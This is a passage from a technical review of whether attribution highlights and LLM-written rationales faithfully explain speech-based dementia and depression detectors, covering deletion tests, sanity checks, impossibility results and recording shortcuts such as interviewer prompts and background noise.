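| The network's own answer, before training | 47.6 | 77.0 |
| The network's own answer, after training with rationales | 90.5 | 86.2 |
| Small classifier on the untrained network, no rationale | 88.9 | 94.4 |
| Small classifier on the trained network, with its own rationale | 93.6 | 91.3 |

Written rationales were not necessary for good results. On LEADS, the small classifier did slightly better without them, although the difference was well within the variation between test splits. Rationales helped more when the training and test data came from different studies. A classifier trained on ADReSS and tested on LEADS had an AUC of 85.3% with them and 77.5% without. But a rationale can improve a classification without accurately explaining it. Wang and colleagues found that rationales could be hallucinated or inconsistent, and warn against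 treating them as faithful clinical explanations without further validation.

The training rationales came from another Gemini model, which was given each correct diagnosis and told not to name it. As a check, Wang and colleagues trained their system with these texts, and it separated impaired from healthy speakers in LEADS perfectly, so the wording must have revealed the diagnosis. A model given a wrong diagnosis would probably write equally clear evidence for it. This situation would arise in Haghbin and colleagues' pipeline whenever it misclassified a patient.

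The system was most often right when its rationale mentioned repetition or self-correction. Among the common types of evidence, it was least often right when the rationale mentioned narrative coherence. Clinical reports often include broad judgements of that kind, and semantic coherence was one of the main impairments in the Alzheimer's report that Haghbin and colleagues used as an illustration.

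Research on language models in general also gives reasons to doubt written explanations. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) cites 2023 work by Turpin and colleagues in which planted cues biased models' written reasoning, so the answer did not always come from the stated steps. In its own experiments, rewording a situation changed the models' reports about themselves although their functional state stayed the same. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) adds that asking a model for an explanation can itself make its answers less accurate, and warns against judging faithfulness from a single run because outputs vary.

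*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), however, found that a model's explanations of its own answers help other models predict its behaviour. The explanations improved predictions by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points for every model tested, but even for the best models they corrected only about a third of the wrong predictions. Self-explanations therefore contain some information about what a model relies on. A similar test for dementia would give clinicians a report and ask how the detector's estimate would change if the patient had said "the stool" instead of "the thing there". Neither Haghbin and colleagues nor Cui and colleagues ran such a test.

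The way a designer asks for an explanation also affects what the model produces. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) had models edit a text so that their own decision would change. Larger models did this more successfully. Guiding the models with rationales made their edits agree better with human reasoning but change the models' decisions less reliably. Haghbin and colleagues guide their writing model with clinical categories to keep its reports within accepted medical concepts. This guidance could also make a report more convincing to a physician but less accurate about the detector.

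## Testing whether a highlight reflects what the model used

A neurologist can judge whether a highlighted phrase sounds like dementia, but she cannot tell from her training whether the detector used it. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately represents how the model reached its prediction.

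An explanation can be plausible or faithful without being both. NeuroXVocal's written reports can be plausible, but nothing ties them to the classifier's calculation. If a detector had learned to respond to the transcription mark "XX", a display that coloured every "XX" would be faithful, but a neurologist would probably mistake it for a software error.

Jacovi and Goldberg advise against using human ratings to measure faithfulness, because anyone who could recognise a faithful explanation would already understand the model. They also reject users' performance as evidence of faithfulness. They give the example of a display that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would trust the highlighted content words more than the punctuation and make better decisions, even though the highlights were unrelated to the model's calculation.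 A display could likewise help clinicians without being faithful.

An explanation of a complex network is unlikely to be perfectly faithful, because every summary leaves something out. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore recommend measuring how faithful a method is for a particular model, task or kind of input.

### Deleting and restoring words

If a display colours the words that mattered most, removing those words should change the output. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for explanations of text classifiers, turn this idea into two measures. Write $p(x)$ for the probability that the model gives its predicted class for transcript $x$, and $r$ for the highlighted words. Then

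$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(x) - p(x \setminus r) \qquad\qquad \text{sufficiency} = p(x) - p(r)$$

where $x \setminus r$ is the transcript without the highlighted words. Comprehensiveness is high if the model loses confidence without them. Sufficiency is low if they are enough, on their own, to keep the model's confidence up, so here a lower number is better.

The invented patient has one clear utterance, A, and two vague ones, B and C. The model gives dementia a probability of 62% for the whole transcript, 18% for A alone and 73% for B and C together. If the display highlights B and C, comprehensiveness is 0.44 and sufficiency is −0.11. If it highlights only B, comprehensiveness drops to 0.05, because C is still in the transcript. A low comprehensiveness score can therefore mean the highlight is incomplete, even if every word in it mattered. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that tests of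 this kind assume the parts of a text contribute independently, but B and C do not.

The result also depends on how many words the tester removes. DeYoung and colleagues rank the words by score, remove the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50%, and average the results:

$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{B}|+1}\sum_{k=0}^{|\mathcal{B}|}\big(p(x) - p(x \setminus r_k)\big)$$

Here $|\mathcal{B}|$ is the number of steps, five in this case, and $r_k$ is the set of words removed by step $k$. In a description of 110 words, the steps run from one word to 55.

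Other researchers use a pair of tests with a slightly different form. A deletion test masks the highlighted words and measures how far the estimate falls. An insertion test starts from a masked transcript, restores the highlighted words and measures how far the estimate recovers:

$$\Delta_{\text{del}} = p_{\text{original}} - p_{\text{masked}} \qquad\qquad \Delta_{\text{ins}} = p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{start}}$$

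Both should be positive for words that support the diagnosis. For the invented patient, adding B and C to an empty transcript raises the probability from 27% to 73%, an insertion effect of 0.46.

DeYoung and colleagues found that plausibility and faithfulness clearly diverged in one of their seven tasks, where a network classified a treatment's effect from clinical trial reports. They measured plausibility by how highly each method ranked the passages that people had marked as evidence, on a scale where a perfect ranking scores 1 and random scores got 0.014. Attention weights got 0.506, but removing the words with the most attention changed the network's confidence no more than removing random words did. Gradient scores barely agreed with the marked passages (0.016), but removing their top words lowered the network's confidence by 4.6 percentage points on average. The network was a poor classifier,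 with an F1 of 0.43, so the small effects are not surprising. On the other six tasks, LIME had the highest comprehensiveness, meaning that removing its top words lowered the network's confidence the most.

### A dementia detector whose highlights failed the test

In August 2026 Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde published one of the few such tests on a dementia detector. Their main model diagnoses by filling in a blank. It adds a sentence naming the recording's source before the transcript, and "Patient has diagnosis", followed by a blank, after it. BERT predicts the missing word. "Healthy" counts as a healthy result, and "dementia", "alzheimer's", "disfluent" and "disordered" count as dementia.

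They compared it with two other versions of BERT. One received only the transcript and classified it in the usual way, from a summary vector. The other also classified from the summary vector but received the same added sentences, to test whether the added wording alone made a difference. They trained all three on 105 health-related conversations from the Carolina Conversations Collection, 57 of them with people who had dementia, and on the 108 training transcripts of ADReSS. They tested them on the remaining 48 ADReSS transcripts. They trained each model five times from different random starting points, which gives 240 test decisions per model.

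The blank-filling model had the highest accuracy, 82.9% compared with 80.8% for each of the others. The difference is five decisions in 240, or one patient per training run, and its AUC was slightly lower than theirs (0.876 compared with 0.891 and 0.882). Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde also trained a simple classifier to predict the diagnosis from the network's internal vectors. It did better with the vector at the blank (macro-F1 of 0.80) than with the summary vector (0.76). Shuffling the diagnoses lowered both scores to about 0.47. The network had evidently gathered diagnostic information at the blank, but this result does not show which words the information came from.

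As measured by Integrated Gradients, the words that pushed the model most towards dementia included "something", "cookies", "out", "anything" and "well". "Lid", "guess" and "cabinets" were among those that pushed it away. Most of the listed words were vocabulary from the picture, conversational markers or traces of transcription. A linguist would struggle to read the list as a description of dementia, but an implausible list can still reflect what the model used.

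The deletion and insertion tests measured faithfulness directly. The table gives the change in the estimated probability of dementia, in percentage points, after deleting or inserting the words with the highest scores towards dementia. Each figure is the mean and standard deviation over the five training runs. A faithful highlight should produce a positive number.

| Model | Test | Top 5% | Top 20% | Top 50% |
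|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank-filling | Deletion | 0.8 ± 1.6 | 0.6 ± 1.3 | −3.2 ± 1.4 |
| Blank-filling | Insertion | −1.9 ± 1.9 | −3.5 ± 4.0 | −9.2 ± 6.1 |
| Transcript only | Deletion | 2.6 ± 2.9 | 1.4 ± 3.3 | 0.7 ± 2.8 |
| Transcript only | Insertion | 3.7 ± 2.3 | 8.1 ± 3.9 | 12.2 ± 5.6 |
| Added wording, usual classifier | Deletion | 3.0 ± 2.8 | 4.3 ± 4.1 | 2.6 ± 4.4 |
| Added wording, usual classifier | Insertion | 2.8 ± 1.9 | 7.9 ± 2.9 | 12.3 ± 4.2 |

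In the most accurate model, masking the words that supposedly supported dementia barely lowered the estimated probability of dementia, and masking the top half raised it. Restoring the words lowered it. The other two models did much better when the words were restored, so the added wording alone can't explain the failure. Masking still had only a small effect on their estimates, about the same size as the variation between training runs. If a clinician removed the highlighted words, the estimate from any of the three models would usually change very little.

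Some of the weakness may come from how the results were averaged. If the averages include the healthy speakers, many estimates were probably low to begin with and could not fall far. The description of the insertion test is also unclear. According to the paper, the test starts with the selected words masked and then restores them. That would reverse the deletion test and give identical figures, but the figures differ, so the starting transcript must have had more words masked, perhaps all of them.

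Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde suggest that the blank-filling model combines the transcript, the added wording and the possible answers in ways that cannot be neatly attributed to single words. Masking may also have interfered with the test. If they used BERT's standard placeholder, the model would have received a transcript with many blanks, although it was trained on this task with one blank at a time.

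A second version of the test ranked words by the size of their scores, regardless of whether they counted for or against dementia. Masking the top half raised the estimate of dementia by 18 points in the blank-filling model, 33 in the transcript-only model and 39 in the third. Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde conclude that many of the highest-ranked words counted against dementia. But a description with half its words missing may also resemble impaired speech, in which case masking almost any words would raise the estimate. Masking the same number of randomly chosen words would help separate these explanations, but the published results don't include that comparison.

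### Whether deletion is a fair test

The risk that damaged text looks like a symptom is one case of a general objection to deletion tests. A detector trains on whole descriptions, so a transcript with a fifth of its words masked is unlike anything in its training data. Hooker and colleagues, who studied image classifiers, argued that if performance then drops, one can't tell whether the model lost information it needed or responded badly to a strange input.

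Hase and colleagues reply that, for a single trained model, the change in words must have caused any change in output, because only the words changed. They still consider strange inputs a problem, because the model's output on them depends partly on accidents of training, and they tried two remedies.

The simpler remedy is to choose the least disruptive way of removing words. One study compared five ways of removing random words from texts and measured how much accuracy two kinds of language model lost. The models lost least when a placeholder replaced the words or the network's attention skipped them. Setting the word vectors to zero was up to 10.5 points worse than the placeholder. Filling the gaps with words to which another language model assigned high probability was often more than ten points worse than the best method. This loss does not prove that the input was strange, because a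 plausible replacement can change what a sentence means, and then the model ought to change its answer. The result is therefore weaker evidence against Covert and colleagues' preference for plausible replacements than it seems.

Their stronger remedy was to include heavily masked texts in training. This made the models up to 22.9 points more accurate on texts with missing words and nearly erased the differences between the ways of removing them. It also lowered many faithfulness scores. On yes-or-no questions about a passage, LIME's comprehensiveness fell from 52 points to 36, so a sizeable part of the original score seems to have come from the ordinary model's sensitivity to damaged text.

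Hooker and colleagues addressed this by deleting the highlighted features from the training data as well and retraining the model. The new model has then been trained on data with the same kind of gaps, but its accuracy shows how much the deleted features help with the task in general. The original detector may have relied on features that a new one can do without.

For an existing detector, the most practical safeguard is to compare deleting the highlighted words with deleting random words, as DeYoung and colleagues do. Random deletions also damage the text, so if deleting the highlighted words changes the model's output much more, that is evidence that the model used those words. Replacing the highlighted words with natural wording avoids the damage altogether, but someone has to write the replacements.

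Hase and colleagues also compared attribution scores with direct search as ways to find words that pass these tests. One search drew many random sets of words and kept the set with the best result. With the same limit on the number of model runs, it beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons. Another search, which improved several random sets step by step, did better still. A display could use such a search instead of attribution scores, but its designer could not then cite the same test as independent evidence of faithfulness, because the words would have been selected to pass it.

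### Scrambled networks and planted cues

Some tests change the network instead of deleting text. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the learned weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, one layer after another, starting from the output. A network with random weights has lost what it learned in training, so its highlights should differ from the original ones.

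Researchers have also trained networks on data with shuffled labels. Such a network can memorise the training examples but does no better than guessing on new ones. If a method produces the same highlights for this network as for one trained on the correct labels, those highlights can't depend on what the network learned from the correct labels.

Plain gradients passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative values on the way back through the network, produced nearly the same maps no matter how many layers were randomized. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines the shapes in a picture without a trained model. People had found these maps convincing because the outlines matched the objects in the picture.

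After several layers had their weights randomised, the Integrated Gradients map still showed the outline of a bird, and ranking the pixels by the size of their scores still gave an order similar to the original. But the signs of the scores became unrelated to the original signs almost as soon as the randomisation began. The outline remains because the method multiplies each gradient by the difference between the input and the baseline, and that difference contains the shape of the bird.

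The same multiplication takes place with a transcript, even though it has no outline. A token whose vector is far from the baseline could get a large score from almost any network. Colouring words by the size of their scores but not the direction may therefore hide the difference between a trained detector and a random one.

Later work qualified these findings. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) left out the multiplication, and the Integrated Gradients maps for images then did respond to random weights. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used new images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed the test on these images, and its maps highlighted the right object. Its earlier failure may therefore have been partly due to images that contained only one object to highlight.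 The paper still accepts that a method cannot explain a model if its output does not depend on that model.

To run this check on a dementia detector, a developer would train a second copy on shuffled diagnoses and compare the highlights. If the word "something" were equally bright in both, its highlight would have nothing to do with dementia. Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde shuffled the diagnoses only for their analysis of internal vectors. Passing the check would prove little, because a highlight can differ between the two copies and still mark the wrong words.

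A stricter test uses images in which the researcher knows which object decides the label, and therefore where the highlight should fall. In 2022 Bastings and colleagues ran a similar test on text. They planted artificial words in the training data so that a particular word predicted the label, trained classifiers on that data, and checked whether each attribution method ranked the planted word at the top. Some of the most popular versions of these methods did poorly even with the simplest cues. Performance varied with the model and the task, so Bastings and colleagues recommend repeating the test for every new combination.

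A developer could plant a made-up word in half the patients' training transcripts, confirm that adding the word to a new transcript raises the model's estimate, and then check whether the method highlights it. This would expose methods that miss even an obvious cue. The test would be less informative about symptoms with no single location, such as a narrow vocabulary, so a method could find every planted word and still miss most of what matters in a patient's speech.

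### When methods disagree

When researchers don't know which features a model used, they often compare explanation methods with each other. In 2022 Krishna and colleagues called the frequent mismatches the disagreement problem. They measured it in several ways, including the share of top-ranked features that two methods have in common and the share that also have the same sign. The data scientists they interviewed often ran into such conflicts and mostly settled them by rules of thumb.

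Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde's two attribution methods, Integrated Gradients and SHAP, often disagreed about which way a word pushed their dementia detector. Of the 20 words with the most extreme Integrated Gradients scores, only 11 pushed in the same direction under SHAP, when about ten would be expected to by chance. The scores were still somewhat related, with a rank correlation of 0.36. Some of the mismatch is probably because the Integrated Gradients scores were averaged over five training runs, while the SHAP scores came from one.

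Two methods can disagree without either being wrong, because they may measure different things, as a leave-one-out score and a Shapley value do. But a clinician who sees only one display cannot tell that a second method would have coloured "cookies" in the opposite direction.

Highlights can also differ because the models rely on different features. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when features are strongly correlated. The proof depends on the Rashomon property, which roughly means that several models predict about equally well while relying on different features. Suppose patients who often say "something" also often say "thing", and that two equally accurate detectors each rely on a different one of these words. A ranking that is faithful to both detectors must put the words in opposite orders, so it is not stable.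 The only way to avoid this is to leave the two words unranked, which makes the ranking incomplete. The paper verifies the proof with Lean, a program for checking mathematics.

When a hospital updates its detector, the accuracy might stay the same while the highlights for an old transcript move to other words. Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde's results contain a hint of this. The word "reach" had the highest average score towards dementia, 0.25, but the standard deviation over the five training runs was 0.19, even though the runs differed only in their random starting point.

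### What the scores cannot guarantee

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a limit on methods that are both complete and linear, which applies even to a single model. A complete method's scores add up to the change in the model's output from the baseline. If a model only adds up a separate function of each feature, a linear method gives each feature the score it would get on its own. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties, and designers often cite such properties as reasons to trust these methods.

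Suppose a detector's only input is the length of the patient's longest pause, and its log-odds of dementia are 2 higher at this patient's four seconds than at a baseline of zero. Completeness then requires the pause's score to be 2. Because this score depends only on the outputs at zero and four seconds, it would be the same whether the estimate was rising, flat or falling around four seconds. A clinician therefore can't use the score to determine whether a slightly shorter pause would have lowered the estimate.

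The theorem extends this to models with many inputs. Take any two ways in which the output might respond to small changes in a feature, such as "rising" and "flat", and any rule that chooses between them from the attribution scores alone. Measure the rule's sensitivity and specificity by its worst result over all the models of each kind. Then

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A coin toss achieves 0.5 and 0.5, always answering "rising" achieves 0 and 1, and no rule based on the scores can guarantee anything better. To prove this, one can build a model with any chosen behaviour near the patient's value and any chosen score, by fixing the behaviour there and adjusting the function further away until it produces that score. Two models can therefore have the same score but respond to the feature in opposite ways near the patient's value.

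The proof requires that the feature can vary smoothly around the patient's value and that the baseline includes values outside that range. It also requires a family of models that includes functions made of straight pieces, which ordinary neural networks can represent. Linear models do not meet this last condition, and their scores are reliable.

Pause lengths, vocabulary ratios and most sound measurements can vary in the way the theorem requires. A word that is only ever present or absent has just two values, so the theorem does not cover it directly, but Shapley values have a similar weakness there. For a transcript with only two utterances, B and C,

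$$\phi_B = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(f(BC) - f(C)\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\big(f(B) - f(\varnothing)\big)$$

where $\varnothing$ is the empty transcript. The first bracket is the effect of deleting B from what the patient said. The second depends on the model's output for B alone and for no text at all. Either of these can be anything without altering the first bracket, so B could have a high score even if deleting it changed nothing.

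These are worst cases, and the scores may be more reliable for a real detector. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore ran experiments on five sets of tabular data and three of images, with ten networks for each. They used the scores to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tables, but no method did better than guessing on the images, where each feature was a single pixel. None of the networks classified text, so it is still unknown how often the scores mislead for transcripts.

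Their alternative is to run the model on altered inputs and observe what happens. Suppose the output can change by at most $L$ for each unit of change in a feature. To find out whether it changes by more than $\varepsilon$ within a range $\delta$, one can test $n$ random values in that range. This never raises a false alarm, and it detects a real effect with a probability of at least

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

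With $L = 1$, a range of 0.05 and a threshold of 0.01, five runs are enough to detect 92% of real effects for one feature. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features, and Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that ten features together need roughly 20,000.

Narrow questions take much less computation to answer than broad ones. If a neurologist wants to know whether saying "the thing there" instead of naming the object raised a patient's estimate, someone can replace the phrase with "the stool" and run the detector once more.

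## Recording and interview artefacts that highlights reveal or miss

A highlight can accurately mark a cue that the model used but that has nothing to do with the patient's illness. If a research team recorded its patients in one room and its healthy volunteers in another, a detector could learn to recognise the room. A cue that predicts the diagnosis in one dataset but is not a sign of the disease is called a shortcut. Researchers also call reliance on shortcuts the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary movements. Test recordings from the same collection contain the same shortcut, so high accuracy on them does not reveal the problem.

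A faithful highlight should help, but the reader must also identify the cue and know that it should not count towards the diagnosis. This is much easier for some shortcuts than for others.

### Questions that give the answer away

In the DAIC-WOZ depression interviews, the prompts spoken by the animated interviewer, Ellie, are selected from a fixed set of 191. Several research groups had found that models did better when they received these prompts as well as the participants' answers, and argued that the questions supplied useful context. Burdisso, Reyes-Ramírez and colleagues (2024), in *DAIC-WOZ*, suspected that the prompts revealed the diagnosis. They trained a Longformer, which is a transformer for long texts, and a graph network, which links words to the interviews they occur in and gives each word and interview a probability of depression. One version of each model received only the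 answers, and another received only the prompts.

On 35 evaluation interviews, the graph network had a macro-F1 of 0.88 with Ellie's prompts and 0.85 with the participants' answers, while the Longformer had 0.84 and 0.72. The published scores imply that the graph network made four errors with the prompts and five with the answers, and that the Longformer made five and nine. The margins are small, but it is notable that a model could classify people this well without any of their words.

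To find out where the graph network's evidence came from, Burdisso and colleagues listed its keywords, the words it scored as more likely to indicate depression than not, and plotted where they fell in every interview. Keywords in the participants' answers were scattered throughout, while those in Ellie's prompts were concentrated in a stretch after the halfway point, where she asks about past mental-health problems. This stretch stood out in nearly all the depressed participants' interviews. They also trained the Longformer separately on the first and second halves of Ellie's prompts. The F1 was 0.60 with the first half and 0.84 with the second, which matched the result with all her prompts.

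Ellie's questions depend on the participant's earlier answers. If a participant reports a diagnosis, Ellie asks follow-up questions, so the follow-ups reveal what the participant said. In one interview, the model used only four of Ellie's questions and did not use "Have you been diagnosed with depression?", which she may ask any participant.

This shortcut is very easy to see because it consists of a few whole sentences in plain English, which a display would attribute to the interviewer. Even so, a clinician looking at one transcript might not object. If the display highlighted a question about whether the patient still goes to therapy, she could reasonably, and correctly, think that people in therapy are more likely to be depressed. But a screening tool is of little use if it mainly finds people who have already told the interviewer about their treatment. It could also fail in a clinic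 where the interviewer asks everyone the same questions.

*When Consistency Becomes Bias* (Watawana, Burdisso and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison to two more datasets. E-DAIC has 275 interviews in the same format, with a fully automatic Ellie. ANDROIDS has 116 Italian interviews by human interviewers told to say as little as possible. The table gives macro-F1, with the 2024 results for comparison. The researchers also used the "development" interviews to choose each model's settings, which tends to inflate the scores on those interviews.

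| Interviews | Model | Interviewer's words | Participant's words |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAIC-WOZ, development (2024) | Longformer | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| DAIC-WOZ, development (2026) | Longformer | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| DAIC-WOZ, development (both years) | Graph network | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| E-DAIC, development | Longformer | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| E-DAIC, development | Graph network | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| ANDROIDS, five-fold average | Longformer | 0.98 | 0.79 |
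| ANDROIDS, five-fold average | Graph network | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| DAIC-WOZ, held-out test | Longformer | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| DAIC-WOZ, held-out test | Graph network | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| E-DAIC, held-out test | Longformer | 0.56 | 0.40 |

The bias seems less consistent across datasets and types of model than Watawana and colleagues describe. On the held-out DAIC-WOZ interviews, the Longformer did much better with the participants' words than with Ellie's prompts, and its advantage from the prompts on the development interviews had nearly vanished since 2024. It is safer to conclude that interviewers' words often carry enough information to classify the participant, so a model that receives both speakers may rely on the interviewer.

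The Italian result is the most striking and the hardest to interpret. The keywords fell on questions about the participant's family, work and past week. The plots show which questions the model used, but not why such ordinary questions separated the two groups almost perfectly. A clinician who saw "talk about your family" highlighted would have no reason to suspect a problem.

### A diagnosis from silence

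Shortcuts in sound are harder to detect. In *Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer’s Disease through Speech*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2024) trained a speech network, wav2vec 2.0, on the original Pitt recordings. Given only the parts where nobody was speaking, joined end to end, it detected Alzheimer's disease with 98.9% accuracy. They repeated the test on Mandarin recordings from a Shanghai hospital and on the ADReSS and ADReSSo benchmarks, whose organisers had removed noise from the Pitt recordings and evened out the volume.

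| Recordings | Accuracy, full recording | Accuracy, silence only |
|---|---|---|
| Pitt, original | 97.2% | 98.9% |
| Pitt, after noise removal and volume adjustment | 82.0% | 63.1% |
| ADReSS | 80.7% | 56.7% |
| ADReSSo | 77.7% | 61.3% |
| Mandarin | 81.0% | 57.3% |

The network must have been responding to background noise, volume or some other property of the recording, rather than to long pauses, which are a sign of dementia. Joining the silences hid the length of each pause. Noise removal would have left the total length of the silences unchanged, yet it lowered accuracy by more than 35 points, to 63.1%. That is probably no better than guessing, because about 63% of the eligible speakers had Alzheimer's disease.

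A network's success on silence shows that the shortcut is available, but not that a network trained on speech would use it. In another experiment, Liu and colleagues trained the network only on the patients' and controls' own speech, then tested it on the interviewers' speech from the same sessions. It still identified the participant's diagnosis 83.1% of the time. Interviewers may talk differently to someone with dementia, which could explain this result, but they presumably do so in Mandarin too, where the same test gave 64.1%. The English network had apparently learned something that both voices shared, most likely the sound of the recording.

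If a display coloured an eight-second gap in this network's input, a neurologist would probably think the patient was struggling for a word. The highlight would be faithful and plausible, but she would completely misunderstand it. If she played the gap, she would hear only background noise and could not tell whether that noise was typical of the patients' recordings. Liu and colleagues print spectrograms, pictures of the frequencies in a sound over time, of one silent stretch from each group, and the difference is easy to see. The neurologist would have only her own patient's recording, with nothing to compare it to.

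The display might not single out the gap. Noise runs through the whole recording, so the windows are redundant, like the two vague utterances, and each would get a low leave-one-out score. Shapley values would divide the effect among all the windows, including those with speech. A reader would then naturally look for the explanation in what the patient was saying. In a system that combines sound with text, the text display might correctly colour the word "something" while the sound branch responded to the room noise.

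One way to separate the effect of a pause from the effect of the noise in it is to replace the noise with background sound from a healthy speaker's recording, keeping the pause the same length. If the model's estimate falls, the noise was raising it. However, someone would only think to try this if they already suspected the noise.

### Other traces of the recording

The preprocessed benchmarks are better but still have this problem. *The Unreliability of Acoustic Systems in Alzheimer’s Speech Datasets* (2024) tested simple classifiers on the non-speech parts of ADReSSo and found an average AUC of up to 0.66, where chance is 0.5. The challenge organisers' cleaning did not reliably help, and one of the paper's own noise-removal methods made the non-speech parts more predictive for one type of classifier.

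The suggested cause is a difference in audio compression that no listener would notice. Software had compressed the original recordings in two slightly different ways, one of which occurred only among the healthy speakers. (The paper is inconsistent about which one.) The difference is clearest between 14 and 16 kilohertz, at the edge of human hearing. The difference at those frequencies cannot be the whole explanation, since the classifiers received only sound below 8 kilohertz, but compression may have left other traces at lower frequencies.

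A set of 39 Spanish recordings from Chile had a more obvious fault. The sampling rate, the number of measurements a recorder takes each second, was 11,025 for 16 of the 21 patients but only 2 of the 18 healthy people. A rule based on sampling rate alone would classify 32 of the 39 correctly, or 82%. Even after the researchers converted all the files to the same rate, classifying people from non-speech audio gave an AUC of up to 0.75. Adjusting the volume and then removing noise brought the AUC closer to chance.

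*The Unreliability of Acoustic Systems in Alzheimer's Speech Datasets* recommends analysing such datasets only through transcripts or manual annotations. This would remove most acoustic shortcuts, but transcripts can have their own, such as marks that a transcriber uses more often for patients. Automatic transcripts might also keep some of the acoustic problem, because speech recognition makes more errors in noisy rooms.

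Conditions other than dementia are also affected. Schu, Janbakhshi and Kodrasi (2022), in *On using the UA-Speech and TORGO databases*, tested classifiers for dysarthria, a difficulty in controlling the muscles used for speech. Most of the classifiers did as well on the non-speech parts of two standard datasets as on the speech, or considerably better. Jouaiti and Ma (2026), in *All I Hear is Noise?*, ran similar tests on five datasets and found that silence often gave scores close to those for full recordings.

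Some of Jouaiti and Ma's results are weaker than they look. On depression interviews, silence gave weighted F1 scores of 0.60 to 0.74, but always answering "not depressed" would give about 0.66 if the test speakers had the same mix as the whole dataset. TORGO, one of the dysarthria datasets, has only 15 speakers, so a test group of one fifth has only three people. The clearest result comes from recordings of people who stutter. All the speakers had the same condition, so they trained a classifier to identify where each recording took place, and it reached an F1 of 0.89 from silence alone. Silence can therefore identify a recording site, so it will predict a diagnosis whenever different sites record different groups.

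They also tried to explain one of these shortcuts using Shapley values. The most important measurement for a TORGO classifier was loudness, which depends on the microphone's position and settings as well as on the voice, so they set all the recordings to the same average loudness. The most important measurements for full recordings then included one related to how the speaker shapes vowels, which looks much more like a sign of dysarthria. But a classifier trained on silence still had an F1 of 0.92, compared with 0.90 before, so the adjustment had not removed the shortcut. A clinician who saw only the second set of Shapley values would probably have found them reassuring.

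### Cleaner recordings are not always safer

Sun and colleagues point out that the Pitt corpus exists in an original version and one cleaned of noise, and that studies often don't specify which they used. Readers therefore can't tell whether the silence result applies to those studies. The corpus providers also haven't published how they cleaned the recordings.

Models trained on cleaned data often scored higher on recordings from the same collection but lower on the independent Lu corpus, where a model trained on the original Pitt recordings did best. Applying the same cleaning method to the training and test recordings helped, but usually not enough to match a model trained on the originals.

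Cleaning recordings can also change a model's answers. Without any training on the task, the audio language model Kimi-Audio had an F1 of 0.67 for Alzheimer's disease and 0.66 for healthy speakers on the original Pitt recordings. On cleaned versions, its scores were 0.73 and 0.45, because it leaned towards diagnosing Alzheimer's disease. Highlighting the patient's words would not show that cleaning had changed the result.

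These findings are hard to reconcile with a shortcut that gives almost perfect accuracy on the original Pitt recordings, because a model that relied on it should do badly on the Lu corpus, which has different recording conditions. Sun and colleagues also found similar accuracy on the original and cleaned Pitt recordings, whereas Liu and colleagues found a 15-point gap. This is possibly because Liu and colleagues retrained the speech network itself, while Sun and colleagues left theirs unchanged and trained a small classifier on its output, which may have been less able to pick up the noise. They didn't test silence alone, so this explanation is a guess. The difference suggests that a shortcut in the data need not affect every model trained on it, and that each detector needs its own test.

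### Looking for a cue nobody has thought of

So far, the shortcuts that people could see in a display were in readable words at a definite place, like Ellie's questions. Shortcuts that came from the sound of the whole recording would be nearly invisible. Experiments with images support this distinction, but they also show that people usually have to know what they are looking for.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted shortcuts in X-rays of hands and knees and in photographs of dogs. They marked all the training images of one class with a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. To confirm that a model had learned the shortcut, they took images that it placed in other classes, added the cue, and measured how often it switched to the marked class $j$:

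$$\text{spurious score} = P\big(\text{predicts } j \text{ with the cue} \;\big|\; \text{predicts another class without it}\big)$$

A model counted as relying on the shortcut if the score was above 0.85, and as normal if the score was below 0.1 for every cue. The same test would work for speech. A developer could add the background noise from patients' recordings to healthy speakers' recordings and count how many the detector then classes as impaired.

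Researchers compared the highlights with an ideal map that marked only the cue, using a similarity measure on which 1 is a perfect match and unrelated images score close to zero. For the tag on hand X-rays, four attribution methods scored between 0.65 and 0.81, so a user who suspected that the model relied on the tag could confirm it. None of the methods reliably showed that a model depended on the blur, even though the researchers knew it was there. The blur is a fair analogy for room noise because it affects a large area and has no obvious shape.

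The methods also produced false alarms. When normal models received hand X-rays with the tag, their highlights still resembled the ideal map, with scores between 0.46 and 0.61, although these models did not rely on the tag. A bright highlight on an examiner's question might also be a false alarm, and deleting the question would be a better test than looking at the highlight.

To test whether highlights can reveal a shortcut nobody knows about, Adebayo and colleagues compared the highlights of affected and normal models on ordinary images without the cue. They concluded that the differences were not enough to alert a user. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), which also compares explanations from models with and without the shortcut, is more optimistic about some methods. Such comparisons are useful for research, but someone with a single detector has no version without the shortcut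 to compare it with.

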